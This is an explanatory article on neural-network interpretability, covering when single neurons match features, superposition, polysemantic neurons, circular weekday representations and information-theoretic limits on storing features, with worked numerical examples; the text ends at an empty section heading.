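# When one neuron stands for one feature: aligned neurons and distributed feature directions in neural networks

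## What are neurons, features and directions?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. The input may represent the brightness of an image's pixels or the words of a sentence, and the output may give a probability for each possible label or next word. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Nobody decides in advance what the values computed between the input and the output will represent.

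Two descriptions of those intermediate values have coexisted for decades. In the first, a single number tracks a single property of the input, such as redness or whether a word is plural. In the second, a property corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and each number takes part in many patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, finds both in Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which discussed concepts spread over many units and also showed networks learning units with a readable meaning. Around 2015, researchers who inspected language-processing networks by hand found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

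### A layer as a list and as a point

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron. A layer of three neurons might produce (0.2, 0, 1.5) for one photograph and (0.1, 2, 0) for another. The list is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the first photograph is at 0.2 on the first axis, 0 on the second and 1.5 on the third. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their spaces have as many dimensions, but lengths, angles and distances work the same way as in three dimensions.

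A neuron computes its value in two steps. First, it takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If those activations are (2, 1), a neuron with weights 1 and −3 gets 1×2 − 3×1 = −1, and another neuron in the same layer with weights 0.5 and 1 gets 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias.) Then it applies a nonlinear function, called a nonlinearity. The simplest common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so (−1, 2) becomes (0, 2). ReLU is elementwise, meaning it is applied to each neuron's number separately. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

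### Where to look inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains one running vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Each layer then applies two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), processes each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites the running vector h. Each reads it and adds something to it:

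h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

These equations leave out a rescaling step before each block. The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

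The neurons sit inside the MLP block, whose standard form is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ has one row of weights per neuron, and each row produces a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. The vector b₁ adds a bias to each sum, and σ is the elementwise nonlinearity, which was ReLU in the original transformer. The values after σ are the MLP activations. W₂ projects them back to the width of the stream, and b₂ adds a final bias vector. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

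Each neuron has its own column in W₂. A neuron with activation 2 and column (0.5, 0, −1) adds (1, 0, −2) to the stream; with activation 0 it adds nothing. Within a trained model, a neuron's contribution can change in size and sign but not in direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a fixed vector that the context activates.

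Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant of the MLP called SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. If the sums are 3 and −2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and the activation is about 2.86 × (−2), or −5.7. Unlike a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative, a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and the two signs may correspond to different kinds of input.

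The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but "coordinate" is a safer word for its entries than "neuron". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. An elementwise nonlinearity, for example, treats a layer's axes differently. Nothing in the idealised equations above does this to the residual stream.

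### What counts as a feature

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, the colour red, or the fact that a noun is plural. The term has proved hard to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers three working definitions and notes problems with each.

- A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two.
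- A feature is a property that people can understand. This leaves out too much, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet noticed.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, though they call it slightly circular and decline to commit to it.

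Under the third definition, every feature has a neuron in some larger, perhaps imaginary, network. Whether neurons match features in a given network then depends only on whether that network is large enough, or otherwise suited, to give those features neurons too. Under the other two definitions, a property could count as a feature even if no network of any size ever gave it a neuron.

Later authors use "feature" for something inside the model rather than in the input. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model handles it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things researchers call features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. But part of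 the confusion comes from ambiguity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that philosophers have long distinguished the content of a representation, the thing in the world it is about, from its vehicle, the internal state that carries it. "The curve feature" can mean either. We need to keep the two separate when asking whether neurons match features, because we are asking which vehicle carries a given content. In what follows, "feature" refers to the content, and neurons and directions are candidate vehicles.

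### Features as directions

Word embeddings supply the standard example of a feature whose vehicle is a direction. An embedding assigns each word a vector, and words with related meanings end up with related vectors. A well-known result, which *Toy Models of Superposition* takes as one of its starting points, is that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen". An invented embedding with only two coordinates shows what is going on:

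| Word | Vector | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | −1 |
| woman | (2, 1) | 1 |
| king | (4, 5) | −1 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 1 |

Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (1, −1), and adding this to "king" gives "queen". A feature direction is the vector along which the activation moves when a feature changes, so (1, −1) is the feature direction for gender. A second direction, (3, 3), represents royalty and leads from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen". Neither coordinate alone separates the words by gender. The first coordinate is 1, 2, 4 and 5 for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", so no cut-off puts both women on one side and both men on the other. The weighted sum in the last column does separate them. An operation that a later layer or an observer uses to recover a feature is called a readout. Every neuron begins with a weighted sum, so a neuron in the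 next layer could perform this readout in a single step.

Real embeddings are messier, but they do contain directions of this kind. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found a direction that captured gender bias, including stereotypes about occupations, in embeddings trained on Google News articles. Elhage and colleagues also mention a direction from singular to plural.

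In general form, the idea is that an activation vector is approximately a sum

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. In the invented embedding, taking "man" as the starting point, "queen" is (1, 2) + 1×(1, −1) + 1×(3, 3) = (5, 4). The features themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways, and no weighted sum of pixels reveals whether a photograph shows a dog. The simple arithmetic begins only once the network has worked out the strengths.

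Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They see good evidence that some concepts have directions, and substantial evidence that not all do. Some concepts seem to need curved or many-dimensional structures, and a direction that works for a concept may not be the only thing in the model that represents it.

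A single neuron is also a direction. In a layer of three neurons, the second neuron's axis is the vector (0, 1, 0). A feature whose direction lies along one such axis is called basis-aligned, and you can read it from one number, that neuron's activation.

### One neuron that matches a feature and one that does not

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, although no one trained the network to find curves. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together the neurons cover the full circle. When the researchers slowly rotated an image that excited one of them, that neuron's response weakened and the response of the neuron for the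 next orientation grew stronger.

Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied one curve detector, labelled 3b:379, in detail. It is active in only 11% of cases, since its weighted sum is otherwise negative and ReLU turns it to zero. They tested it with feature visualization, a method described in *Feature Visualization* that starts from random noise and uses the network's derivatives to adjust the image, step by step, so that the neuron responds more strongly. This produced a curve every time, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the labels (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, curve facing another way) fell into distinct ranges of activation. Simple computer-drawn curves raised the neuron's activation as far as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and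 brightness made little difference. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how the neuron works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

The evidence is best for strong activations, which are rare. Most of the time 3b:379 is inactive or barely active, and most of the images labelled as curves seem to fall in that range, partly because of labelling errors. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attribute the rest to mislabelled images and noise, and conclude that any second function must be rare. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic, and 3b:379 is one of the best-documented candidates.

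Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of the same network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these share some subtle visual trait, because feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Such neurons make a network harder to follow because, if a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. *Zoom In* proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions.

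Cammarata, who co-wrote that article, no longer accepts this reading and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its canonical examples. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions began with one function and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

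Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic therefore depends in part on what counts as one concept (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). It also depends on whether one looks at what activates the neuron or at its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

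The curve detector and the cat-and-car neuron come from the same network and training run, so neither can serve as the general rule. How does describing a network in terms of neurons differ from describing it in terms of directions? Does a network need to align its features with its neurons to keep the information the features carry? If not, under what conditions do they align anyway?

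## What does a claim about neurons say that a claim about directions does not?

Describing a layer by its directions assumes less than describing it by its neurons. The directional account is the sum given above, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, in which the directions (d) stay the same for every input and only the strengths (a) vary. The neuron-level account adds the condition that each direction lies along one neuron's axis and no two features share a neuron. Each direction is then a "one-hot" vector, meaning that it has a single non-zero entry, as (0, 1, 0) does.

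Any layer that fits the neuron-level account therefore fits the directional account too, but the reverse does not hold. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, redness and size. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with redness 2 and size 1 produces (2, 1), and you can read each feature from one neuron. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same input produces

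2×(0.6, 0.8) + 1×(−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

Weighted sums of the two numbers recover the redness and the size, although neither number equals either one. The redness is 0.6×0.4 + 0.8×2.2 = 2, and the size is −0.8×0.4 + 0.6×2.2 = 1.

Setting the first neuron to zero affects the two layers differently. In the aligned layer it gives (0, 1), which removes the redness and leaves the size unchanged. In the other layer it gives (0, 2.2), so the redness readout falls from 2 to 1.76 and the size readout rises from 1 to 1.32. The neuron-level account rules out such side effects. It also limits a layer of m neurons to m features, a limit the directional account does not set.

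In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a neuron's axis can be special. The axis may recur, meaning that independently trained networks, or a network and a brain, develop units with similar patterns of response. It may also line up with a property that people can name. Recurrence does not imply a nameable meaning, because two networks could share a neuron whose function nobody can describe. Both properties are matters of degree. A neuron that responds to several things may still respond more selectively to one of them than a random mixture of neurons would, so de Varda and colleagues deny that the existence of polysemantic neurons is enough to show that the axes are meaningless.

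### Four tests for "this neuron stands for this feature"

Someone who says that a neuron stands for French text could mean any of four things:

- Selectivity: the neuron is active only when the text is French.
- Coverage: the neuron is active whenever the text is French.
- Exclusivity: no other neuron carries the information that the text is French.
- Use: later layers rely on this neuron's activation.

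Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are French and that a neuron is active on 40 passages, all of them French. Its selectivity is 100%, which makes it monosemantic, but its coverage is only 40%. A researcher who looks only at the passages that activate the neuron will not notice the 60 French passages on which it is inactive. A neuron that is active on all 100 French passages and on 100 Italian ones has full coverage but only 50% selectivity.

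Suppose that three neurons all copy the same feature, each with an activation equal to the strength of "French". Each passes the tests of selectivity and coverage, and later layers may use all three, but none passes the test of exclusivity. The feature's direction is (1, 1, 1), which lies on no neuron's axis. A layer can therefore consist entirely of monosemantic neurons without being basis-aligned. If a later layer adds up the three activations, silencing one neuron leaves two thirds of the signal, so an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the neuron is unimportant.

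A neuron can also track a feature perfectly even if the network never uses it. For example, a neuron might activate on all French text and nothing else, but have no effect on the output because all the weights leading out of it are zero. Looking at which inputs activate the neuron wouldn't show this, so researchers who study single neurons also switch them off and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

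Whether a feature has its own neuron can depend on how the feature is described. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, neurons that all respond to curves, so none of them meets the test of exclusivity for the feature "curve". A curve at one particular orientation comes closer to having its own neuron, although a curve whose orientation falls between those of two detectors activates both.

### Four properties, from loosest to strictest

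Elhage and colleagues list four properties that a representation may have, each stricter than the last.

1. It is decomposable if we can describe it in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on one another's values. A pattern that meant "plural" for nouns and "past tense" for verbs would not give us a separate feature "plural".
2. It is linear if each feature has a direction.
3. It is free of superposition if no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the other features' directions.
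4. It is basis-aligned if every direction is one-hot. This requires a privileged basis, since otherwise the axes are no different from any other directions.

The directional account requires the first two properties, decomposability and linearity, while the neuron-level account requires all four. Elhage and colleagues expect the first two to be widespread and the other two to hold only in some networks.

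"Toy Models of Superposition" defines superposition using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of a pair of directions, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. A representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which happens exactly when some direction is a weighted sum of the others. This is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

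Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If all three features have strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when all three are absent, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot product with each direction is 1 for the first feature, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. The −1 is interference, a false signal that one active feature adds to the readout of another. A ReLU would remove it here. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they are seldom active together.

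It may cause no error if the features are correlated in the right way. Suppose that the third feature's strength always equals the sum of the other two. The activation is then (−a₂, −a₁), and weighted sums of these two values recover all three strengths exactly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore separately defines superposed features that a linear readout can recover and those that need a nonlinear one.

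Features can have directions that are not at right angles without being in superposition. If two features lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a dot product with the first direction gives the first feature plus 0.6 times the second. But a readout with weights 1 and −0.75 cancels the second feature and recovers the first exactly.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often treat "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as the same thing. But polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is only one explanation of it. A layer of two neurons is enough to separate them:

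| | Not in superposition | In superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Directions on the axes | (1, 0) and (0, 1): each neuron carries one feature | (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1): the first neuron carries two features with opposite signs |
| Directions off the axes | (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6): both neurons respond to both features, and weighted sums recover each feature exactly | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97): both neurons respond to all three features, and the readouts interfere |

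Polysemantic neurons appear in every cell except the top left. In the bottom-left cell, there are only as many features as neurons, but the features are at an angle to the axes, and a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. In the right-hand column, there are more features than neurons, so no rotation can do this.

The top-right cell is empty if alignment means that each feature has a neuron to itself, as Elhage and colleagues assume when they rank basis alignment as the strictest property. If alignment requires only that each feature's direction lie along some neuron's axis, two features can share a neuron and the cell is not empty. The two features could share it with opposite signs in a SwiGLU layer, but not after a ReLU, which never gives a negative activation.

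Superposition in a layer of neurons implies polysemanticity, because if there are more features than neurons, at least two features must share a neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) follows the common explanation that neurons are hard to interpret because the model encodes more features than it has dimensions. That may well be true of large language models, but polysemantic neurons alone are not enough evidence for it.

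The distinction affects which remedies can work. Disentanglement researchers try to train networks whose coordinates match the main features of the data, and they often assume that a few features explain the data. A method built on that assumption may work in the bottom-left cell but fail in the bottom-right one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement has been difficult.

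Some neurons look polysemantic because of the computation they perform. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some neurons would help to approximate the square of x + y, and others the square of x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron responded to both, even though the layer has more than enough neurons to represent the two features separately. But x + y and x − y could equally be called the layer's features, and then no neuron mixes features. Whether a neuron mixes features therefore depends on which features the researcher lists, and measuring the neuron does not determine that list.

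Partial alignment makes the table's categories even less distinct. Elhage and colleagues call a representation partially basis-aligned if each feature's direction has only a few non-zero entries. With four neurons, one could assign each feature to a different pair, giving directions such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). There are six pairs, so four neurons can represent six features. This layer is in superposition, and each neuron helps represent three features, yet two neurons are enough to identify any feature that occurs alone. One of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored ten features in five neurons using pairs of this kind. There is also no natural cut-off for "a few". A direction with two non-zero entries out of 4,000 is nearly as easy to inspect as a single neuron, but one with two out of four uses half the neurons in the layer.

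### The older debate over local and distributed codes

Much of this disagreement predates modern networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) describes the two extreme positions as one neuron per concept and a fully distributed, "holographic" code.

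Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes use networks of simple units efficiently, and they list automatic generalisation among the advantages. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern, it will also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, because the gorilla pattern is similar. If each animal has its own unit, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not change the gorilla unit's, so some extra process has to spread the knowledge. They grant that a local code makes it easier for the network's builder to know what each part stands for, but warn that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

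In their distributed codes, each active unit represents a "microfeature" of the item, and the combination represents the animal. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, likewise treats concepts as patterns over many units and single units as having finer-grained meanings. A network that represents animals this way is distributed with respect to animals but may be basis-aligned with respect to microfeatures, so people could correctly call it either one while appearing to disagree.

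"Distributed" has a second ambiguity, which Elhage and colleagues illustrate with sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A local code has one neuron for each object, including one for red triangles. One distributed code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour, and this separation makes it decomposable. Another gives each object its own on-off pattern across just four neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. This second code is closer to superposition, and it fails if two objects appear at once, because their patterns mix. Elhage and colleagues add that a code can use every neuron to represent every input and still have no superposition, as long as the feature directions are at right angles.

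De Varda and colleagues summarise a similar argument in neuroscience about whether single cells or populations of cells represent features. Some neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to the orientation of an edge, and some in the human medial temporal lobe fire for one person across different formats, which supports the single-cell view. But many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, and their responses shift with the context. This behaviour, called mixed selectivity, supports the population view. The answer seems to vary with the brain region and the task.

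### Features that need a plane

Both accounts assume that a feature has one strength and one direction, but the day of the week may need more than that. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a readout needs both coordinates to distinguish all seven days.

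Two directions are enough to describe the circle, but they may not be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent features, or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this sense, because a place's latitude could vary independently of its longitude, whereas on a circle each coordinate constrains the other. Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how much one coordinate reveals about the other at the rotation that makes them most independent, and how many points fall close to a single line. By these measures, the weekday circle was harder to split than typical groups of directions in the same model. Altering the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also gave evidence that the models use it for sums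 such as counting forward from a given day.

The directional account needs only a small change to cover this case. Each term aᵢdᵢ becomes Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span a line, a plane or a slightly larger space. Engels and colleagues still consider the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. The neuron-level account needs a larger change, because its nearest equivalent is a plane spanned by two neurons' axes, and neither neuron would be selective for any one day.

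More recent work questions whether the circle is a continuous quantity at all. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekday positions in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation around it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They then tried to find inputs that the model places between two days:

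- Stating the time of day shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size out of the plane, along the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.
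- Prompts that were unsure between two days moved the activation inwards, towards the centre of the ring, and left it near one of the two days.

The time-of-day result clearly fails the test of use. The plane contains a small, systematic trace of the hour, but the model does not appear to rely on it. The uncertainty result is what we would expect if each day had its own direction, with a strength that tracks confidence. On that reading, the circle consists of seven one-dimensional features that never fully occur together, superposed in two dimensions. Gupta and colleagues conclude only that the ring behaves like seven discrete states. They note that weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. Part of the step-like pattern also comes from the model's output scores for the weekday names.

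### Which methods each account supports

If individual neurons stand for features, a researcher can identify a neuron's feature from the inputs that activate it, then switch the neuron off and attribute the change in the network's behaviour to that feature. De Varda and colleagues cite many such studies of language models, which report neurons for punctuation, number agreement, emotional content and particular programming languages. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, researchers would learn no more from these studies than from studying random directions.

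The directional account supports methods that first search for a feature's direction. A researcher can train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples, or use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of candidate directions without labels. Adding a feature's direction to the activation can then steer the model's behaviour. Linear methods have found directions for whether a statement is true or false, and have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from the language model BERT. These methods remain valid when features align with neurons, since a neuron's axis is one of the directions they can find, but neuron-based methods may fail when features do not align with neurons. Some features need a plane rather than a single direction, and steering them along a fitted curve makes sense only if the points between the known values also represent something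 in the model.

Some approaches assume even less than the directional account. Grindrod defends the view that a word's meaning lies in how near it is to other words, so two models can represent the same meanings with different axes, or even with different numbers of dimensions. Representational similarity analysis, a standard way to compare networks with one another and with brains, also often relies on the distances between activation vectors. A rotation preserves those distances, so two systems can match perfectly on this measure even if one has a neuron for every feature and the other has no such neurons.

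## How can a network lose no information when no neuron matches a feature?

Rotating a layer's activation vectors preserves the information in them and the distances between them. If a layer of m neurons represents n features linearly, its activation vector is h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of the n features and each column of W is the direction of one feature. The encoding is lossless if h and W determine x exactly.

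A decoder can recover every input x from its activation vector Wx exactly when W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose W has full column rank and two inputs x and x′ produce the same activation vector. Then W(x − x′) = 0, so the columns of W add up to zero when weighted by the entries of x − x′. Because no column is a weighted sum of the others, all of those weights must be zero, so x = x′. Conversely, if some column is a weighted sum of the others, then Wv = 0 for some nonzero vector v. The inputs x and x + v then produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can recover both.

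When the condition holds, the formula for recovering the features is

x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh

It requires WᵀW to have an inverse, which is also Elhage and colleagues' criterion for a representation without superposition.

The neurons' axes play no part in this condition. A rotation Q changes W into QW, and because QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

An aligned code with one neuron per feature is lossless, so every rotated version of it is lossless too. Alignment is rarer than losslessness. If n = m and you fill W with random numbers from a normal distribution, W has full column rank with probability one, which makes the code lossless, but it is aligned with probability zero.

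### A rotation by 45 degrees

The smallest example has two features and two neurons:

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

For a rotation, the inverse of W is simply its transpose, so the decoder is

x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

x₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Decoded features |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) | (1, 1) |

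Each neuron responds equally strongly to both features. The first neuron is at zero when both features are fully present and also when both are absent, so someone who recorded only that neuron could not tell from a zero whether either feature was present. But the two neurons together store both features exactly.

A later layer needs no extra step to use this code. Suppose a neuron in the next layer must compute 3x₁ − x₂. In an aligned code, its weights would be 3 and −1. Here they are 2.83 and 1.41, because (4h₁ + 2h₂)/√2 equals 3x₁ − x₂. Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, all linear codes whose feature directions are at right angles are equivalent for a linear readout.

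### What a ReLU can destroy

The equivalence can fail if the layer applies a nonlinearity to h. The features (0, 1) produce (−0.707, 0.707), which a ReLU turns into (0, 0.707). The decoder then returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A better decoder would not help, because the features (0.5, 0.5) also produce (0, 0.707). Whenever the second feature is stronger than the first, the ReLU sets h₁ to zero, and the output depends only on the sum of the two features.

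Adding a bias of 0.707 to the first neuron before the ReLU solves the problem. The features (0, 1) now give (0, 0.707), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The decoder subtracts 0.707 from the first number to get (−0.707, 0.707), then converts that back to (0, 1). The features (0.5, 0.5) now give (0.707, 0.707), so the two inputs no longer produce the same neuron values.

This bias is large enough if both features stay between 0 and 1, since h₁ is then never below −0.707. If the second feature could reach 2, the bias would have to be 1.414, and if its strength had no limit, no bias would be enough. The bias also keeps the first neuron active when neither feature is present, which is wasteful if activity uses energy. An aligned code for non-negative features needs no bias, because its activations are never negative.

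Some nonlinearities, such as tanh, do not cause this loss. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 but never maps two different numbers to the same value, so in exact arithmetic a decoder can undo it neuron by neuron. A network with ReLUs can also preserve the information by using an extra neuron instead of a bias. If one neuron computes ReLU(h₁) and another computes ReLU(−h₁), subtracting the second output from the first always gives h₁.

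### Two features in one neuron

If a network has fewer neurons than features, W cannot have full column rank, so no decoder can recover every possible x. But the network only has to handle the inputs that occur, and sparse features are rarely active together.

Take a single neuron that stores two non-negative features as

h = x₁ − x₂

and let the next layer read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The features (0.9, 0) give h = 0.9, which the next layer reads as (0.9, 0). The features (0, 0.4) give h = −0.4, which it reads as (0, 0.4). Both are exact. But if the features are (0.9, 0.4), then h = 0.5 and the readout is (0.5, 0). The second feature has vanished and the first is too weak by the same amount, 0.4.

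The readout is exact unless both features are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. The code also requires that the features are never negative, since otherwise (1, 0) and (0, −1) would both give h = 1. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of features stored in opposite directions like this in toy networks trained on sparse features. When they removed the ReLU from the readout, the networks kept only as many features as they had neurons.

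### Many sparse features in few neurons

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers, x, from a shorter list of weighted sums, h. The standard method is to find the x that would produce h and whose absolute values have the smallest total. For example, suppose two neurons store three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the activation vector h is (−1, −1). The third feature at strength 1 would produce this vector, with a total of 1. The first two features at strength −1 each would also produce it, but with a total of 2, so the method gives the third feature alone.

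Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the classical result for n features of which at most k are active at once. There is a matrix W with

m = O(k log(n/k))

rows for which this method recovers every such x exactly. The O means that m grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets. Leaving the constant aside, a million features with at most 100 active would need about 920 neurons, and a billion features with at most 100 active would need only about 1,600.

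The guarantee holds only if no input has more than k active features and W is suitable, which is usually true of random directions but not of every matrix. The decoder must also know W and carry out a search, and exact recovery requires h to be free of noise. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network layer, with one weighted sum and one nonlinearity, is a much weaker decoder. They add that the number of active features may grow with the total. If every feature is active with a fixed probability p, then k is about pn, and the number of neurons needed is proportional to n × p × log(1/p). For p = 0.001, this gives about one neuron for every 145 features, again ignoring the constant. The network still needs far fewer neurons than features, but the number of features no longer grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

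A linear readout requires more neurons than a search does, because of interference. If k features are active, the total error stays below ε as long as the dot product between any two feature directions is below ε/k. Random directions achieve this with about k² log n/ε² neurons. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions needs far fewer, even if the weights that read a feature differ from the feature's own direction. So doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the neurons needed for a search but roughly quadruples those needed for a linear readout.

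The k² applies only if the readout must work for every possible combination of k features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a number of dimensions that is enough for a given combination when the directions are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable. That number grows as k log n. Suppose 10 of 100,000 features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and the readout may be off by up to 0.5. By Vompa's formula, about 1,350 neurons are enough for a 99% chance of success without noise. Garg and colleagues' random construction, which covers all combinations at once, would need about 22,000.

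Typical inputs probably matter more to a network's performance than the worst case, so Vompa's figure seems more relevant. But the directions in a trained network are not random. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Their interference then helps the readout on ordinary text but may hurt it on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

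### Lossless and readable are different properties

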